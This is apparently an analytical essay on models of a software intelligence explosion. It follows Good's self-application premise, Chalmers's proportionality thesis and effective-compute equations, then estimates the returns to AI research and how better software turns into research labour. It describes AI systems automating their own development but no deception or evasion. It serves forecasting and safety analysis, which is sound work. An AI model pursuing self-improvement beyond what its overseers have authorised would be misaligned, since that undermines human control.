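# Effective compute, AI research output and the premise of self-applicable intelligence

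## Good's argument and the models that followed it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems design their own successors, each better than the last, and AI progress becomes far faster than human researchers could make it. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Economists and AI researchers have since modeled it with equations, and it has become less remote as AI systems take over research work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.

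The equations assume that improving AI software increases the research AI can do by a predictable amount. Good made an assumption about intelligence at much the same point in his argument. Whether the two assumptions are equivalent depends on exactly what Good assumed.

### The premise of 1965

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

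That is nearly the whole argument. The paper is mostly about the first machine, which Good expected to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and about a theory of how groups of brain cells combine, which might explain part of the machine's behaviour. He declined to speculate about the later machines: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" So the paper doesn't explain what makes a machine good at design, or how much better each machine would be than its designer. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out that the process repeats, which the 1965 text only implies. One system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research.

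The repetition is where the argument takes on its real commitments. It works if three claims are true:

- intelligence is one quantity;
- more of that quantity makes a system better at designing AI;
- better design raises the same quantity again.

Together these make up the self-application premise, the idea that intelligence can be turned on itself and raised.

A machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, whether its performance comes from one trait or a thousand unrelated skills. Good's argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity only in the next step, where the machine designs a "better" one. If the successor were better at chemistry but no better at designing machines, the improvement would stop after one generation. If all intellectual abilities rise and fall together, a better successor is always a better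 designer, and an explosion in design ability is also an explosion in every other ability.

It seems almost obvious that more intelligence improves AI design, since people who are good at thinking tend to be good at engineering, but design also takes time and equipment. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading AI system can take three months or more, and a more intelligent designer who has to wait just as long loses part of the advantage.

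Better design does not necessarily raise intelligence again, because most of the ways engineers improve machines have nothing to do with how intelligent the machines are. A redesign that lets the same AI system run on half the chips is a real advance, but the system still produces the same answers, at half the price.

### Chalmers and the proportional gain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument with numbered premises in *The Singularity*, which makes it easier to see where it could fail. The paper distinguishes AI of at least average human intelligence, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (AI+), and AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse (AI++, or superintelligence). It defines a significant difference in intelligence as the gap between the first AI+ and its creator. If every system significantly more intelligent than its creator can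 create one significantly more intelligent than itself, the resulting series of systems reaches superintelligence after enough steps.

The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every system is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough to reach it. Chalmers also considered a series with diminishing returns, in which a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Those gains total only about 21 percent even if the series never ends, so every generation can improve on the last without causing an intelligence explosion.

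The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers took diminishing returns to be perhaps the most serious of these structural obstacles but still found the thesis plausible, partly because small differences in intelligence between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is some evidence that more intelligence improves design, but not that better design produces more intelligent systems, since the computers of Turing's day were not more intelligent than Turing. None of the 27 commentators on the paper in a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* focused on the proportionality thesis, although the philosopher David Thorstad has since criticised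 the growth assumption behind it.

Chalmers knew that many people deny that intelligence is a single measurable thing, and he offered a second version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. This version uses two abilities, G and H. G is any ability that amplifies itself, in that a system with more of G can create systems with proportionately more of G. H is an ability that people care about, such as skill at some kind of reasoning, and it must rise when G rises far enough. Programming ability might serve as G. If humans can build a better programmer than themselves, and better programmers build better programmers in the same proportion, then programming ability explodes and whatever correlates with it rises too.

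The second version assumes less than Good's premise because it doesn't suppose that one trait underlies all thought. It leaves open how G relates to other abilities, which has to be settled separately for each one. Chalmers found it easier to believe that the capacity to do science would increase with G than that the capacity to be happy would. But the loop still depends on one quantity, measured on one scale across very different systems, and the proportionality thesis still has to be true of that quantity.

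### Speed and intelligence

An older argument for explosive growth doesn't require any increase in intelligence. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made it in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and human-level AI systems take over processor design. After two years their speed doubles. They now do two years of work in one year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Chalmers pointed out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, and noted in a footnote that Solomonoff had also discussed a "population explosion", a rapid increase in the number of artificial AI researchers.

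In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter further developed the distinction between a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computational resources, and an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. He imagined a simulated society running on a computer that gets faster. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice nothing and behave as before, but in less time. The same applies to software. If two programs give identical outputs for identical inputs and one finishes sooner, it is hard to see why the faster one should count as more intelligent.

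Extra computing power could instead go into extra inhabitants, in which case no individual gains anything and individual intelligence stays bounded. The society as a whole may still produce more inventions per year, and Hutter allowed that one might regard it as a single organism whose intelligence grows, like an ant colony. But it is not obvious how that would scale, and Hutter saw no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the result. For a simulated society on a fixed amount of computing power, he judged an intelligence explosion implausible even with better algorithms. The paper contains no derivation of that judgement, an important gap because recent models address the same case of improving software on fixed hardware.

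Speed and intelligence are harder to separate when only the thinker speeds up. An agent that thinks faster while its environment stays the same has longer to consider each move, and Hutter accepted that its decisions would then be more intelligent as judged from outside. Many algorithms also give better answers with more computing power. An AI researcher working for a company whose deadlines and chips do not speed up is in roughly this position, so a faster researcher may well be more useful. Hutter concluded that it is not easy to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

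### Effective compute

The recent models avoid the boundary by measuring something else. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) divides the sources of AI progress into hardware and software. Hardware progress means more computing power, from either more chips or better ones. Software covers nearly everything else: the AI system's structure, training method and data, and the tools built around it.

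Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by how efficiently the software uses that power, relative to a baseline year. If a company trains a new system with ten times the computing power it used in the baseline year, and its software gets three times as much out of each unit of computing, the new system has 10 × 3 = 30 times the effective compute of the old one. The company would have needed 30 times the computing power to get the same result with the old software.

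The efficiency half of the product can mean either training efficiency or inference efficiency. Training efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train a system to a given level of capability. If a system took 100 days to train last year, and the same chips can train an equally capable one in 50 days this year, training efficiency has doubled. Inference efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to run a trained system of a given capability. Eth and Davidson report an OpenAI measurement that the compute needed to run leading image recognition systems at a constant level of performance fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017. Inference efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months.

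The difference matters once the systems are AI researchers. When inference efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of the same researcher on the chips it already owns. Doubling training efficiency instead cuts the cost of producing the researcher, without changing how many copies fit on those chips. The company can keep the saving or spend the same amount to train a larger system, and Eth and Davidson note that larger systems tend to perform better and have new abilities. Because gains in training efficiency can become gains in capability, they keep the distinction between the two in principle but describe it as fuzzy in practice.

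The term "effective compute" has more than one meaning. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it for the research input that a company's chips supply when they run AI systems, measured in human-researcher equivalents. This is close to what other work calls research labour, and it depends on the compute used to run AI systems, not to train them. Anyone who equates this meaning with one based on training compute assumes both that a better-trained system supplies more research and how much more.

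### From software to labour and back

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe the classic scenario as a feedback loop in AI software. A software intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration driven by this loop while the stock of hardware stays fixed. The usual starting point is full automation, when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. AI systems running on the company's chips then do research that improves the software, and the better software lets the same chips supply more research labour, which finds further improvements. Research labour here means the work that goes into AI research, counted in equivalent copies of one fixed researcher.

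However, each improvement takes more work than the last, because the easy ones are made first. Progress accelerates if the supply of labour grows fast enough to outpace this rising difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't. Researchers model this balance with a few equations from growth economics.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert AI researchers, at running costs similar to those of today's systems, a single leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. They add that, with full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply that workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

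Ord observes that recent work has often focused on the efficiency of AI rather than its intelligence, an approach he finds appealing because it avoids the very difficult problem of measuring intelligence. A typical model assumes that AI can already do research as well as a human, then tracks how efficiently it can do so. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more exactly, a "labour explosion". Such a model might still give a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would when that was worthwhile. However, nobody has yet modelled the growth of intelligence itself.

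Chan and colleagues describe a workforce that is "larger, smarter, and faster". "Larger" corresponds to Solomonoff's population explosion, "faster" to the speed explosion, and "smarter" to the growth that Good wrote about, but the equations usually combine all three into a single total of research labour. Tadepalli objects that using a single total implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

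The recent models can be read as either dropping Good's 1965 premise or moving it into the link from software to labour. If better software adds labour only by running more copies of a researcher that is already good enough, the premise is dropped, because no system in the loop has to be more intelligent than the one before it. If better software also produces better researchers, the premise remains, and modellers have to explain how much more research a more capable system does and why that proportion should hold from one generation to the next. Chalmers had to answer the same question about intelligence and design.

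## The equation that turns better software into research labour

In the simplest models of a software intelligence explosion, research labour is proportional to the quality of AI software, so software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. This rule is central to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, simulate AI progress after full automation. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that better software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it will compress more than ten years into one.

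### The three equations

The Forethought model consists of three equations:

- Software progress: rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)
- Research input: R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)
- Labour: L = dS

S is the level of AI software, L is the labour that goes into improving it, and C is the computing power available for experiments, which stays fixed. R combines L and C into a single research input. Davidson and Houlden set the constants a, b, c and d to match growth rates at the start of the simulation. Growth after that depends on the exponents λ, β and α.

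The first equation comes from growth economics, where Charles Jones used it in 1995 to describe how researchers produce new ideas. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software on the left and a × R^λ ÷ S^β on the right. More research input makes software grow faster, while a higher level of software makes further growth harder.

The exponent λ measures how well research effort adds up when many researchers work at once. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and some jobs can't be split up, a problem economists call "stepping on toes". Davidson and Houlden's median estimates correspond to λ = 0.6, which means that doubling the research input makes software improve about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. At their value of 0.25, each doubling of software cuts the growth rate from a given research input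 by about 16 percent.

Jones wrote the equation for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. It sets no hard limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that the equation therefore implies that enough AI researchers would produce unlimited software progress almost at once. In practice, the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

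The second equation accounts for those experiments. Its exponent α is the percentage by which research input rises when labour rises by one percent and computing power for experiments stays the same. Davidson and Houlden's medians correspond to α = 0.5. At that value, doubling labour raises research input by about 41 percent and the pace of software progress by about 23 percent.

Ho and Whitfill derive a lower α from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should equal its elasticity. They estimate computing's share at 59 to 75 percent, depending on which costs they include, and settle on about two thirds. That leaves an α of one third for labour, which cuts the returns to research by a factor of three and lowers all their central estimates from above 1 to below 1.

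The form of the second equation also lets labour replace computing power without limit. At α = 0.5, a company that loses half its computing power for experiments can keep its research input constant by doubling its labour, however little computing power it has left. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested how well the two inputs replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The result depended on how they measured experiments. According to Ho and Whitfill, labour and computing power look like substitutes if small experiments are good enough. If useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, the two are strong complements, and a fixed supply of computing power would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, however much labour AI supplied.

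The third equation closes the feedback loop. If labour stayed constant, improvements would get harder to find and nothing would make up for it, so each doubling of software would take about 19 percent longer than the last (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). With L = dS, each doubling of software also doubles the labour available for the next one. Putting the three equations together gives

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(β − λα).

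At the median values, β − λα is 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, so each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. Progress accelerates when λα is greater than β, that is, when the returns to research, r = λα/β, are greater than 1. Here r is 1.2, and Davidson and Houlden consider values from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. They also make r fall as software approaches a ceiling, because a constant r above 1 would lead to infinite progress in a finite time.

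Not all software gains can go into research labour. As progress speeds up, a company has to train each new system faster than the last, and it can use some of the gains to shorten training instead of making the system more capable. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant of their model that accounts for this trade-off. In a typical explosion in the main model, software doubles about five times before the pace of progress doubles, compared with about six times in the variant. The chance of compressing three years of progress into one hardly changed.

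### Two ways to get proportional labour

Chan and colleagues use a shorter model in the supplement to their paper. It leaves out limits on computing power and data:

rate of change of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is research labour. The paper's key question is how E grows with A once AI does all the research, which it answers for two extreme cases.

If software improvements only make inference more efficient, the same chips can run proportionally more copies of the same AI researcher, so labour grows in proportion to efficiency. Ord writes this as L = CA, where L is labour, C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers and A is their efficiency. The extra copies may get in each other's way, but λ already accounts for that.

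In the other case, every improvement is a gain in capability. A now stands for training efficiency, and the company uses each gain to train better AI researchers rather than run more of them. To keep labour proportional to A, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises linearly with these capability gains, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

Suppose that training efficiency doubles and a company trains a new system with twice the effective compute of the old one. The assumption that research labour is proportional to effective compute holds only if each copy of the new system does as much for AI research as two copies of the old. A new copy might do as much as five old ones if the old system kept choosing the wrong experiments and the new one doesn't. It might do hardly more than one if the old system was already good enough at the work. The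 number of chips is the same in both cases, so counting chips can't show which is true.

Both cases give E = kA, where k is a constant, and the same condition for acceleration, λ > β. Ho and Whitfill draw the same distinction in a footnote to their model. They write that the equation is exact if A is inference efficiency, but that if A is training efficiency, it holds only when the effective number of researchers is linear in training compute.

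That footnote matters because labour is certain to be proportional to A when A is inference efficiency, but existing estimates of r for AI research take their figures for λ and β from training efficiency. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how similar the returns are under the two measures, and that a proper estimate would include both kinds of improvement and weigh them against each other. Tadepalli has since tried to estimate returns for inference efficiency, using the falling price of running open AI models at a fixed level of performance. Because that evidence covers few models and a short period, he combines it with three estimates based on training.

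### When labour is not proportional

Most real progress lies somewhere between these extremes. A better training method can produce a system that is both more capable and cheaper to run, and the two gains don't have to add up to exactly one extra unit of labour for each unit of training efficiency. A more general equation allows for this:

labour = k × A^θ

A is training efficiency, and θ, the labour response, is the percentage by which research labour rises when training efficiency rises by one percent. If θ is 1, as Chan and colleagues assume, labour is proportional to training efficiency. If θ is 0.5, training efficiency has to quadruple for labour to double. If θ is 2, doubling training efficiency quadruples labour.

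Putting this into Chan and colleagues' model makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λθ − β). Growth accelerates only if λθ is greater than β, and each doubling takes 2^(β − λθ) times as long as the last. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research.

| Labour response (θ) | λθ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
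|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.79 | 29% | 6 months |
| 1 | 0.39 | 76% | 18 months |
| 0.72 | 0 | 100% | 45 months |
| 0.5 | −0.31 | 124% | 12 years |

Chan and colleagues worked out only the case where θ is 1. They start from a first doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, and find that after about 17 months software would be improving ten times as fast as today. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The other rows are new calculations that change θ but keep the same starting point and exponents. Like the original, they ignore limits on computing power.

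Ten doublings make training efficiency about a thousand times higher. They take a year and a half if labour is proportional to training efficiency and twelve years if θ is 0.5, so a modest error in the assumption changes the timeline greatly. The break-even value of θ is β/λ, or about 0.72. An explosion therefore requires labour to keep up with most of the gain in training efficiency, but not all of it.

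Progress could still be fast with a value below 0.72. The value determines whether progress speeds up or slows down from its starting pace, and full automation could raise that pace a great deal by itself. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that software progress becomes eight times faster when full automation arrives. If the first doubling took an eighth of 4.5 months, ten doublings at θ = 0.5 would take about 18 months instead of 12 years. This rapid progress would gradually slow, whereas at θ = 1 it would keep speeding up.

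The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by about 2.6, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Tadepalli's model rules out any λ above 1, and Ho and Whitfill describe exponents like this as unrealistic. They attribute this to a shortage of data, which makes the individual exponents hard to estimate, and hope the ratio between them is more reliable.

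The break-even point in the table depends only on that ratio, but the change in doubling time also depends on the sizes of λ and β. If λ were 0.6 and β fell in proportion, to 0.43, break-even would still be 0.72, but doubling times would change less from one doubling to the next. Each doubling would take 89 percent as long as the last at θ = 1, and 110 percent as long at θ = 0.5.

Limits on computing power raise the threshold. With the second equation of the Forethought model added back, growth accelerates only if λαθ is greater than β. Using Chan and colleagues' averages, the break-even value of θ rises from 0.72 to about 1.4 if α is one half, and to about 2.2 if α is Ho and Whitfill's one third. An explosion would then require each doubling of training efficiency to considerably more than double research labour.

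Whether θ is likely to be that high depends on what counts as labour. In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden count only the number of copies. They infer from research on how to divide training compute between a larger system and more data that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a system by a factor of two to four. This corresponds to a θ between 0.5 and 1, and the lower break-even value of 0.72 is near the middle of that range. When they also count improvements in capability, they estimate that θ is about 2.

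### Proportional by definition

θ does not appear anywhere in Davidson and Houlden's equations, because of the unit they use for software. In their model, software doubles when the same computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI system in parallel. If an improvement makes the system faster or more capable instead, they translate it into copies. An improvement that speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would also counts as one doubling of software.

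The simulation begins by replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. At the median exponents, having 30 copies makes software progress 2.8 times faster, and the extra speed multiplies the pace by another 5.5. Speed helps more because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. With the same exponents, a company would need about 290 copies at human speed to match one copy that thinks 30 times as fast.

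This way of measuring software makes it proportional to labour by definition. No experiment could disprove L = dS, because an improvement that supplied less labour than expected would count as a smaller improvement in software. Similarly, an engine with twice the horsepower does the work of twice as many horses by definition. How much engineering it takes to double an engine's horsepower is a separate question that has to be answered by measurement.

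For AI software, the corresponding question is the value of r, which in this model is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. The model measures software in equivalent copies, but nobody has records in that unit. The best data Davidson and Houlden could find concern training efficiency in computer vision, which doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. To convert this into r, they had to decide how many doublings of copies each doubling of training efficiency counts as. They chose 2, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, which raised r from 1.4 to 2.8.

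That factor of 2 is the labour response, and it also sets the speed of the simulation. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency, including improvements made after the main training run, has recently doubled every six months. They assume that software has doubled every three months, because each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of copies.

Further adjustments bring r down from 2.8 to the final median of 1.2. They raise it for improvements made after the main training run, then lower it because experiments and hardware would no longer grow and because returns tend to diminish over time. Each adjustment changes r by roughly a fixed proportion, so the final median still includes the factor of 2. If a doubling of training efficiency were equivalent to only one doubling of copies, the same steps would give a median of about 0.6. The model's central prediction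 would then be that software progress slows down after full automation, rather than speeds up.

The choice of unit can't remove θ. If S is defined as A^θ, where A is training efficiency, labour is proportional to S for any value of θ. But the exponent for rising difficulty in the equation for the growth of S is then β/θ instead of β, so r becomes λθ/β. With Chan and colleagues' averages and no limits on computing power, r is 1.4 if θ is 1, 2.8 if θ is 2, and 0.7 if θ is 0.5. Tadepalli points out that the level of technology in such models has no natural units, so data can establish only the ratios between exponents. His condition for growth in efficiency, λη > β, where η is the response of labour to technology, has the same form as λθ > β.

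The definition itself assumes that every improvement in capability is equivalent to some number of copies. Tadepalli's objection about first-year students and Alec Radford applies here, and Chan and colleagues share the doubt. If they are right, some improvements are worth more than any number of copies, and the unit cannot measure them.

Ho and Whitfill point out that r could move in either direction, so the models do not necessarily underestimate the effect of capability. The returns to intelligence in research may be extremely high, which would raise r. But if the output that matters is intelligence rather than efficiency, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, and slower growth in output for the same research effort means a lower r.

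Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they treat capability as a single "abstract scalar" that stands for how good AI systems are at AI research. This makes S very similar to Chalmers's G, the ability that amplifies itself. They also assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years, and they note that this assumption could fail if companies have to use large amounts of compute to generate training data.

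The assumption that θ is constant is the counterpart of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, and diminishing returns could undermine both in the same way. If θ began at 1 and declined as systems improved, Chan and colleagues' averages imply that progress would accelerate only until θ fell to 0.72. After that, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

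## What the record of human AI research can show

The labour response θ describes the half of the feedback loop in which better software leads to more research labour. The best-known measurements are of the other half, in which research labour leads to better software. They come from years when humans did almost all AI research, and economists and AI researchers use them to estimate r, the returns to research.

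### One growth rate for computer vision

Davidson and Houlden's starting value of 1.4 for computer vision comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). Erdil and his co-authors took a single figure for software progress from earlier work, which found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. For labour, they counted the people who wrote papers that the publication database OpenAlex lists under both computer vision and deep learning. If efficiency and labour both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. That gives 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months.

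Erdil and colleagues preferred a Bayesian estimate, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it using data. Using the growth rate narrowed their 90 percent range for r from between 0.03 and 37.5 to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44. The growth rate alone was enough to rule out extreme values, but not values below 1.

The data were not enough to test whether the extra authors caused the progress, which the method assumes. Erdil and colleagues use data on productivity in the United States from 1948 to 2014 to show how risky that assumption can be. Even with 66 yearly changes, they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The two series rose together so closely that, for separating λ from β, they contained about as much information as three independent observations.

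The best data in the paper come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each update improves its play. With 255 measurements, Erdil and colleagues found an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times as much. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the paper, put more weight on chess than on computer vision because the chess data were better. However, Erdil and colleagues measured research input for chess by the number of tests run on proposed changes, which depends on computing power as well as people.

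Epoch AI also pointed out that the estimates use different measures of software. The data for computer vision measure training efficiency. The estimate of 1.58 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, uses sample efficiency, or how little experience the system needs. Doubling one could add much more research labour than doubling the other, so the two values of r would need different values of θ.

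### Authors, staff and computing power

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, again using authors as the measure of labour. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent credible interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

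These intervals reflect uncertainty within the model, not the chance that author counts are a poor measure of labour. For example, language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer of a neural network. The idea came largely from computer vision, so the people who developed it contributed to language models without being counted. Missing a constant share of the workforce would not change r, because r depends only on growth rates. But a new, narrow field usually grows faster than the wider field around it, because it starts with so few people. A broader count would then show slower labour growth and give a higher r for the same progress.

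Ho and Whitfill also tried an estimate based on an AI company instead of papers. After late 2022, by their figures, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models tripled. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. The value of r depends on how much of the progress to credit to computing:

- If staff get all the credit, r is 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.3.
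- If computing power counts for two thirds of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, input grows at 1.15 and r is about 0.96.
- If computing power then stops growing, only labour's one third still counts, and the effective return is about 0.32.

The last case is the one that matters for a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill's range for computing's share puts the return between 0.23 and 0.40. They suspect that data from OpenAI alone understate r, because the company also benefits from academic research, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly. Even so, r would have to be about three times as high to reach 1.

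Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and get an r of about 1 when staff and computing power grow together. They assume that training efficiency, staff and computing power all triple each year. The efficiency figure is the weakest of these assumptions, because the published estimates they list range from 1.5 times a year at small scale to ten times a year, which would put r anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1.

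They also found no public data on how much AI companies spend running AI systems that do research. That spending was probably small until recently. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Estimates for earlier years therefore mostly reflect human labour, but researchers using later data will have to separate the contributions of people and AI.

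### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

A further problem with historical estimates is that some of the measured gains in efficiency may come from the growth in computing power itself. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the training efficiency of language models rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), they considered whether new algorithms had changed how steeply performance improves with computing power, but left this effect out of their main model because they judged it negligible.

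Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. They measured how much more computing power the older versions needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for innovations they couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to a factor of less than 100.

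Most of the missing progress seems to come from replacing an older neural network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and is the basis of today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data adds another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress the team could explain, counted in doublings.

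The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. A small error in the LSTM trend would change it a lot. The Transformer's growing advantage within the experiments is much better supported.

This growing advantage can produce a misleading value of r. Suppose a company adopted the Transformer in 2017 and invented nothing afterwards, but trained a larger model every year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM would keep rising, but only while its computing power grew, because each larger model benefits more from the same invention. Anyone who divided this rise by the growth in the company's staff would find a healthy return to research in years when the research achieved nothing.

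Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how much the choice of baseline matters with a series of ever larger Transformers that activate only part of the network for each input. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which their advantage stays at a factor of two.

For models trained with about 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that total progress over roughly a decade could be as low as 20-fold. A 20-fold gain is 4.3 doublings, compared with 14.4 for a 22,000-fold gain. With the same growth in researchers, the estimate of r for language models would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6. This probably overcorrects, since AI companies would enter a software intelligence explosion with an enormous stock of chips, and new inventions could work well at that scale.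 But the true value of r for fixed hardware is probably lower than the historical one, and Chan and colleagues also expect that growth in computing power has biased estimates of r upward.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

If the best inventions look unremarkable in small tests, researchers need large experiments to find them. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on how far extra labour can make up for a lack of experiments.

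The study used 27 annual observations from four AI companies. Its method assumes that a company will use more computing power per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by one percent relative to that price. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can largely replace computing power, whereas if it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits how much the other can contribute.

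Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58 if research depends on the total amount of computing power. If research depends instead on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, their estimate is −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

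The two results differ because the price of computing fell while the size of experiments grew. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when one input can replace another. But training runs grew so fast that a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies that spend a larger share of their budget on experiments when the price rises probably can't do without them.

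Whitfill and Wu note one reason to doubt the first estimate. If only total computing power mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the result, but it changes the result completely. The second estimate also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power used for training. This holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, although the estimate is supposed to show how companies vary that number. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

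The disagreement affects how much r matters. If the elasticity is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth is the usual r > 1. If it is below 1, even a very high r isn't enough. Software progress would have to accelerate by itself with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

### Why r does not reveal θ

Better data on human research could in principle solve all of these problems, but it still wouldn't show whether full automation leads to accelerating progress. Growth accelerates if r × θ is greater than 1, and the human record can be used to estimate r but not θ. If r were exactly 1.4 for human researchers working with fixed hardware, θ would have to be above about 0.7. An r of 1.9 would lower that threshold to 0.53, and an r of 0.32 would raise it to about 3.

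The researchers in the record were not a product of the software they improved. When training efficiency in computer vision doubled, nobody could run twice as many researchers. Universities and companies hired them, often because the field was doing well. The data do contain a number that looks like θ, since the number of authors doubled about 0.7 times for every doubling of efficiency. But that number describes hiring and funding in a fashionable field, and it would have been different if funding had been different.

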